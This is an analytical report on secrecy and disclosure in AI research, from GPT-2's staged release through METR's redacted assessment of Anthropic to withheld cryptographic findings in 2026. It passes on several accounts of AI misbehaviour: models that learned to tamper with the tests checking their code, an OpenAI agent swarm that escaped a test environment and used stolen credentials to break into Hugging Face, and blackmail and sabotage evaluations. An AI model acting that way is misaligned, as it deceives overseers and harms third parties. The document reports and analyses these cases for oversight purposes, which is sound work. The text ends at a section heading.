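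The Cornell results made OpenAI more cautious at first. In one group, 72% of people found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected GPT-2's better attempts. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning makes a staged release hard to stop, because each model only has to be slightly more convincing than the last. The larger increase, 0.65 points, had come with the second of the three models, which OpenAI released in August.

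OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful, but its own caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's writing. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 50,000 posts on a website with a million human posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers, while acknowledging that it would also help people evade detection.

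The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. Outside such tests, OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. This is modest reassurance, because people could run the released models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and competent spammers would have had no reason to disclose their use.

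### How outsiders reproduced it

OpenAI had withheld the trained model but explained the method in its paper. GPT-2 was a larger version of the company's earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Several developers of similar systems, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also held back their largest versions.

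Connor Leahy, then a student, was one of the people who tried to reproduce GPT-2. He co-founded Conjecture almost three years later. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account, describes about a week of training on hardware that Google provided for free. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July, explained his reasons at length and asked readers to change his mind.

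An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince Leahy to withhold his model. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued that the precedent mattered more than this particular model. He said that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns and not punishing people for delaying a release. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, published on 13 June, Leahy (2019) announced that he would not release his model.

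Leahy had also found that his copy was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, so he described his restraint as mostly symbolic. His code stayed public, and anyone with enough computing power could try again. One forum commenter thought he should have emailed OpenAI before issuing a public ultimatum. Another replied that Shlegeris would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had kept his plan private, which Shlegeris confirmed. Public debate worked well here because everybody already knew what GPT-2 was, so Leahy could explain his reasons without giving anything away. Someone with an unknown design idea could not explain their reasons as easily without revealing the idea.

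In late August, two master's students at Brown University released a full-sized copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of another team's model, rebuilt the data from Reddit links and used about $50,000 worth of computing power from Google. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

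The students' release was a case of the unilateralist's curse, since several other groups had held back. It is less clear that the students were wrong, because OpenAI released the original model about ten weeks later. By then other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its release plan partly to give future developers an example of one.

OpenAI had expected others to copy GPT-2 and had wanted only to limit who could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. It gained about six months, which the four partners used, so the delay was useful even though it didn't prevent anything. Keeping the weights secret would soon have lost its value anyway. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model at about $20, roughly 1/2,500 of the Brown students' estimate.

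Jack Clark, who had helped make the decision, later compared it to a trader being right about the market but wrong about the timing. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the fear "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. That method also depends on security. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

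In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had treated the weights as a data hazard. The 2019 announcement also contained a more important idea, that a model trained only to predict text learns to translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree, and would probably improve with more data and computing power. Others had suggested similar things, but GPT-2 was strong evidence for the idea, which OpenAI pursued in GPT-3 and later models. OpenAI published this evidence on the first day. It said that nobody could control such research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", though Tamsin Leake and others later wanted such a slowdown. For someone deciding whether to share an AGI design idea, the paper is a closer comparison than the weights, because the paper is what spread the idea.

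### From withholding models to withholding methods

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns". It also expected sharing safety research to become more important. This passage, which is still in the charter, does not mention competition.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's abilities, limitations and safety, but leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", listing competition first. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

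This reversed OpenAI's approach to GPT-2. In 2019 it published how it had made GPT-2 but withheld the full version, whereas in 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. The safety argument must have changed too, because hiding the architecture does little to stop a paying customer from writing spam. Secrecy may slow down other developers, which helps safety if they would be less careful than OpenAI, and helps OpenAI's sales either way.

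Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, has been more explicit about not wanting to speed up AI progress. It said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on making AI more capable for this reason. In every field of research, it weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of advancing capabilities, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. This policy is more flexible than MIRI's, but it depends on predicting what research will lead to, as would have been necessary with the induction head paper.

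Google DeepMind had been one of the most open AI laboratories. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing and had to wait six months to publish papers that the company considered strategic, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer.

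At the end of 2026, the three companies' practices look similar for capability methods, and none of them publishes the architecture of its strongest models. Anthropic publishes detailed safety findings, such as how it made Claude less likely to resort to blackmail in tests. OpenAI still promises in its charter to share safety research. Altman's 2026 principles are about releasing products and include no rule for publishing research, though he promised that the company would be open about changes to them. For information on Google's practices, the public has to rely mainly on what its staff told reporters in 2025.

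Companies still restrict some models. Anthropic's model Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. In 2026 Anthropic gave it to more than 40 technology companies and briefed the US government. RubicOnline, a student newspaper, compared this to the alarm over GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos. It had already found the flaws, whereas OpenAI had only predicted that GPT-2 would be useful to criminals. The restriction on Mythos gave the companies time to fix the flaws.

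### Safety or commercial advantage

These companies would have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret even if AI were harmless. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University that offers some evidence of how much such motives limit publication. His team examined all 317 AI companies that had been privately owned and worth more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all citations to the companies' papers, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more of the papers the study counted.

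The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it overstates how secretive they are. Most of these companies probably did not withhold research for fear of hastening AGI. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry, gave the simpler explanation that an AI company gains little by disclosing a technical advance, whereas a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher noted that nobody had paid Google for it.

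A company that profits from secrecy may still have a sound safety reason for it. If a more efficient training method would help a careless rival, keeping it private may benefit both the public and the company. But a company has an incentive to find danger in whatever is profitable to hide. Outsiders cannot assess the danger without seeing the method, so they have to judge the motive from the company's behaviour.

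One sign that a company keeps its capability methods private for safety reasons is that it still publishes its safety findings. Anthropic largely fits this pattern. But a company that cared only about profit might do the same, because safety papers attract staff and goodwill and rarely help a competitor win customers. Publishing safety findings is therefore only limited evidence of a concern for safety. If a company withholds findings about its products' faults, that is stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because the secrecy is hard to defend on safety grounds.

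Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A company can have good reason to keep a rival's security flaw quiet until the rival has fixed it. Withholding poor test scores is harder to justify, because they don't show anyone how to build a more powerful system.

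Publishing embarrassing results is better evidence of good faith, because it hurts the company. Anthropic's blackmail finding made unwelcome headlines. But the company chose to publish it, and the public can't know which other findings it withheld. Independent evaluators could help, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

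How long a company withholds something also suggests its motive. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full once it judged the remaining risk to be small. A company worried about safety would set each delay according to the danger, so some papers would come out at once and a few would wait for years. DeepMind reportedly holds all strategic papers for six months, which looks more like a way to protect products. The safety case for hiding GPT-4's architecture must also have weakened, because anyone can now download and study Kimi K3, a much newer model.

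Giving up revenue would be more convincing evidence that a company is acting for safety than any publication policy. Hiding how a system works costs a company little if it can still sell the system, but refusing to sell it costs a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon have to decide whether to keep their newest models off the market. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies were worried about releasing these models. More than two dozen sources told her that AI's power was outgrowing people's ability to control it.

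Restrictions on criticism are much harder to justify. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised a *Washington Post* report that many employees at DeepMind's London laboratory had signed agreements not to disparage the company. One employee said such criticism was often the only way for the public to learn about potential harms. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed its contracts for new ones. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would be enough to keep a dangerous design secret. A ban on criticism also covers people who reveal no technical details, so it mainly protects the company's reputation.

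### What companies must now disclose

AI companies' first promises to disclose safety information were voluntary. At an international summit in 2024, Google and others pledged to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the model became available, and that British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust. Google had said it tested the model before release and that more information was coming. OpenAI was also weeks late with the equivalent document for its Deep Research system, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2025).

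Two laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

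| | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | A summary of the content used for training |
| What officials get | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | On request, the model's architecture, size, training methods and main design choices; for the riskiest models, also reports of serious incidents |
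| What companies may keep from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The technical documentation, which officials must treat as confidential |

Neither law requires companies to publish capability methods. The EU arrangement is a form of tiered sharing, because officials can see design choices that competitors cannot. California's law mostly concerns dangers and precautions, which fits Bostrom's view that the public can prepare for AI without the technical details.

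The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories send the Commission full reports on the risks of their most advanced models. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out from these sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

California likewise allows redactions for both commercial and safety reasons, so a company can still give both at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the original for five years, so investigators may later be able to compare the stated reasons with the missing text.

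The public will learn less about models that companies use only internally, including any that their own staff consider too dangerous to sell. California's large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. California law also protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they tell the authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger. It does not give them the same protection if they post their concerns online.

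## METR and the publication of evidence about AI capabilities

A few outsiders see the internal models that these laws leave largely hidden from the public. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what advanced AI systems can do and tells the public about the risks. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became independent under its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial risk assessments. An evaluator that keeps its findings private has largely failed at its job, so it has less room to stay silent than an alignment researcher, who can drop a worrying idea and work on something else.

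### What ARC Evals left out in 2023

At the start of August 2023, ARC Evals published a description of some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It had built agents from these models to learn whether the models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. ARC Evals did not publish transcripts of the agents' actions, details of their design, or a detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. This made failures hard for readers to interpret, since an agent may fail because the model is weak or because the testers gave it poor tools.

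Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the project from the start, thought the team should eventually share much more. He explained why in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the team's request but on his own behalf. He argued that developers who underestimate a system will take too few precautions, for instance against theft, and that even careful developers may wrongly assume an AI can't tell a test from real use. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

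He expected the harm from faster progress to be smaller than the benefits of sharing. The people pushing AI forward hardest already know what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. They are also running short of chips and trained researchers, which limits how much extra enthusiasm can speed them up. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. If sharing cut a 10% risk of catastrophe to 8%, for example, acceleration would add back between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points.

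Christiano also considered whether publishing would be a unilateral act. He believed that most researchers concerned with AI safety supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority opposed it. His reasoning is close to the imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommended, although he estimated the result himself.

### Half a day back for each day lost

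Christiano argued in part that speeding up progress on agents now would slow it later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, many cheap improvements would remain to be made, and agents could suddenly improve once companies spent more. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that each day of acceleration from better agents would be offset by half a day of slower progress later, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

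He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study dangerous failures directly. If *r* is the fraction of a day given back and *w* is the value of a later day compared with a present one, each day of acceleration has a net value, in present days, of

net value = r × w − 1

| Given back later (*r*) | Value of a later day (*w*) | Net value in present days |
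| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1.0 |

Christiano's own guesses, in the second row, exactly break even, so he was ambivalent about improving agents and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it to make AI safer. The last row might apply to policy work, because he thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

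He did not calculate the five-to-ten ratio from these figures, but it depends heavily on them. If 0.4 of each day lost to acceleration is recovered later, and later days count double, the net loss is 0.2 present days. If nothing is recovered, the loss is a whole day, five times as much, and the ratio of benefit to loss falls from between five and ten to between one and two. Sharing would still be worthwhile, but with little room for error.

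### How the argument has aged

Agents have since become the main commercial use of AI, and developers spend heavily on them. By Christiano's reasoning, this makes acceleration more harmful than it was in 2023. He expected more of the lost time to be recovered in neglected areas, where investment had room to grow, and agents are no longer neglected. The present may also be the later period he hoped to lengthen. If so, time lost now is more valuable, and there is less time left to recover it.

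His prediction about safety was less accurate. He wrote that agents might become as useful as people before "any serious form of reward hacking" appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. He had in mind programs such as AutoGPT, an early agent that prompted a language model for one sensible step at a time. Nobody had trained the whole system to maximise a score, so it was unlikely to cheat.

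Developers then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some models learned to cheat, for instance by tampering with the tests that checked their code. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed a more serious incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task.

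Christiano's reasoning about AutoGPT may have been sound, since he had named heavily optimised, opaque systems as the main danger, but he was wrong about which kind of agent people would build. That mistake weakens his claim that helping to develop agents does little harm, but it strengthens his case for publishing transcripts. An agent that rewrites its own test looks successful to anyone who sees only the score, while a transcript, the kind of record ARC Evals withheld in 2023, exposes the cheating.

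METR has become more open about such records. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it withheld some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato listed these omissions in a forum comment and said that none had affected METR's conclusions.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

The omissions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could become too fast for anybody to supervise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen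 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times as fast. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests.

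| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

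METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026) explains that this is compatible with a doubling of the rate because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may teach the researcher nothing.

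Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

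This is the concern about acceleration that Christiano had weighed, and it is convincing for some of the evidence. Anthropic had shown METR how it divided its computing power between different kinds of training and how well each kind was working. A competitor could use these figures to decide where to spend its own money, even without learning any techniques. The concern barely applies to an estimate of how fast a company is moving. One reader concluded from Christiano's post that it is bad to share methods for training the underlying model and good to share test results, but the evidence METR needed included both.

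When only an evaluator sees the full text of a risk report, other readers can miss how uncertain its conclusions are. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Knowing that figure would not help a competitor train a better model, so the danger of speeding up AI development does not justify leaving the public with a more reassuring impression.

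METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What readers can still check

A reader can collect the test scores of Anthropic's released models and try to reproduce part of the trend, but the main finding depends on models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of internal models rule that out. If Anthropic releases these models or their successors, outsiders will be able to test whether they fit the trend,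 but by then the warning will be less useful.

Outside readers can't check the 80% figure, which METR called substantially uncertain, or the analysis of what might slow progress, which Anthropic redacted. METR acknowledged that, on both points, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR has criticised Anthropic in public before. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply confirm what they already believed. Anthropic broadly agrees with the assessment too, but this is weaker evidence because a company that sells AI has some interest in being told that its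 AI is unusually useful.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text in November. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) described the missing information as commercially sensitive and likely to accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

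Byrne's request is harder to refuse than the first one. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it, and EU officials can already demand some technical details in confidence. A committee of politicians may be more likely to leak than a small group of evaluators, but Anthropic could let the politicians read the text without keeping a copy, as WHO's experts did with the bird flu papers. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, and supported a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted text.

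### Who may publish, redact or delay

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would therefore show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access much like an employee's.

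In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of such agreements vary, even between the same two organisations. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may do | What the company may do |
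| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Draft the summary and approve the final text | Review and edit the text |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published November 2026 | Publish, and disclose whether redactions affected its findings | Redact any non-public information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Publish its risk assessments | Require some redactions, but not veto a report |
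| Four groups at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Publish independently, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The right to disclose redactions may be the most valuable item in the table. Without it, METR could have published the same conclusions in November, but readers would not have known how much evidence was missing. In March 2026, METR also read the complete version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). Such reviews make it harder for a company to withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret.

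A ban on vetoes protects an evaluator only while it has access. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the 2026 assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also find it hard to refuse a request for delay. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers cannot repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret, but several evaluators with the same access could check one another's work.

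Each additional evaluator is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched systematically for weaknesses in METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies may reasonably limit what they share with evaluators until they are confident in the evaluators' security.

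### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access agreements work only if a company's staff know what they may tell an evaluator. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The *Journal* later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not specify what the information was.

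The researchers gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

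These accounts conflict over the motive but could both be partly right about the events, since a researcher can have permission to talk to METR and still send it something through the wrong channel. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had named the rule each researcher broke, which it could probably do without repeating the information. The researchers' belief about the motive is also hard to test, because outsiders have not seen the messages. OpenAI's work with METR continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

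The three researchers feared that the dismissals and how OpenAI communicated about them would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That is plausible whichever account is correct. An employee who is unsure what they may share will tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. Conjecture's lists of approved facts, which its staff could share without asking again, would have helped here. OpenAI could write such a list with each evaluator at the start of an investigation and name someone to settle doubtful cases the same day.

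### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Six evaluators are a small audience for research that may matter a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that AI companies would by default keep AGI secret for months while using it to build something stronger. He expected their leaders to fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. He estimated that companies already took three to nine months to announce a leading capability after creating it. If progress has since doubled in speed, the same delay now conceals as much progress as a delay of six to eighteen months did then.

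He thought this was unsafe because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the new system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would be in a hurry and have an incentive to believe that all was well. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI with the wrong goals that its owners believed to be safe. He also thought it unethical because, even if the AI did as it was told, those few people could use it to take power over everyone else.

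Kokotajlo once believed, much as Bostrom did in 2017, that openness would intensify a race that the least careful developer might win. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He proposed that companies publish how well their internal models perform and explain publicly why they consider them safe. Employees could criticise these explanations without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models for safety work. He did not propose releasing the weights, which terrorists could use.

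The obvious objection to publishing what a secret model can do is that a hostile government might learn what to steal and how urgently. Some of the ten thousand researchers might also be working for that government. Kokotajlo acknowledged that malicious people would learn some things sooner, but thought officials and company leaders would exaggerate this harm. He expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening through spying and hacking, whether or not the American public knew. He pointed out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

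That answer is persuasive for facts about what a model can do, since spies would probably learn those first. It is less persuasive for access to the models, because ten thousand accounts give attackers many more chances than six desks in a guarded office. But developers could adopt his proposals separately, publishing test scores and safety arguments without opening the models to anyone.

A commenter on the post argued that even if the public knew everything, no existing institution could reliably turn humanity's wishes into instructions for a superhuman AI, so power would still end up with the developers or the president. This is a serious objection to the idea that openness prevents a concentration of power. It is a weaker objection to the safety argument, because an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model does not need political power to report it.

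## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies made the models' dangerous capability public but withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

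The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government gave the first public warning, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to the companies, these newer algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

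Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the warning the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His confirmation helps because outsiders can't check a finding they haven't seen, and AI companies benefit from looking powerful. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is not fully independent.

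Anthropic publishes some of the attacks its models find. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November, the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum algorithms. None of these attacks threatened a system in use. Anthropic's choices fit a rule of withholding attacks on systems people already depend on and publishing the rest.

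### What the announcement reveals

Even without technical details, the joint statement contains information that both attackers and defenders can use.

| What the companies disclosed | What an attacker learns | What defenders can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some cryptography now in use has weaknesses | A search is worth the effort | Treat replacement as urgent |
| The fault is in the underlying mathematics | Studying the algorithms may pay off more than studying one company's software | Plan to replace algorithms instead of waiting for a patch |
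| The US post-quantum standards are unaffected | The older algorithms are the better target | Choose a replacement with some confidence |
| Two companies found weaknesses separately while testing AI models | Powerful AI models can help with the search | Assume that others will succeed too |
| Both companies will move their own systems by mid-2027 | The companies consider the danger serious | Use their schedule as a benchmark |

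In Bostrom's terms, the companies treated their methods as a data hazard and accepted an attention hazard to warn people. That seems a good trade, because most of the middle column would not surprise a government code-breaker, while many organisations needed a reason to hurry. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own moves after the government's warning. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organisations with more complicated systems to prepare for faster change in cryptography. Agility here is the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything around it.

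Saying nothing would not have kept the subject quiet for long. By 28 November people were already speculating that AI companies had cryptography results too dangerous to publish, as Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. There were also rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which is widely used to secure online transactions. A vague warning allows such rumours because people can't tell which systems are safe. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the 2 December announcement.

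The weaknesses may not stay secret until the repairs are finished. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks between the companies and the government went back to the summer, and that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both reports are right, a Chinese developer may already have a model as capable as the ones that prompted the talks, though the developer would still have to look in the right place and pay for the computing. The NCSC gives the highest-priority British systems until the end of 2030 for repairs, so a lead of a few months would cover only a small part of the work, and the warning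 had to come early to be of much use.

### The request to stop the research

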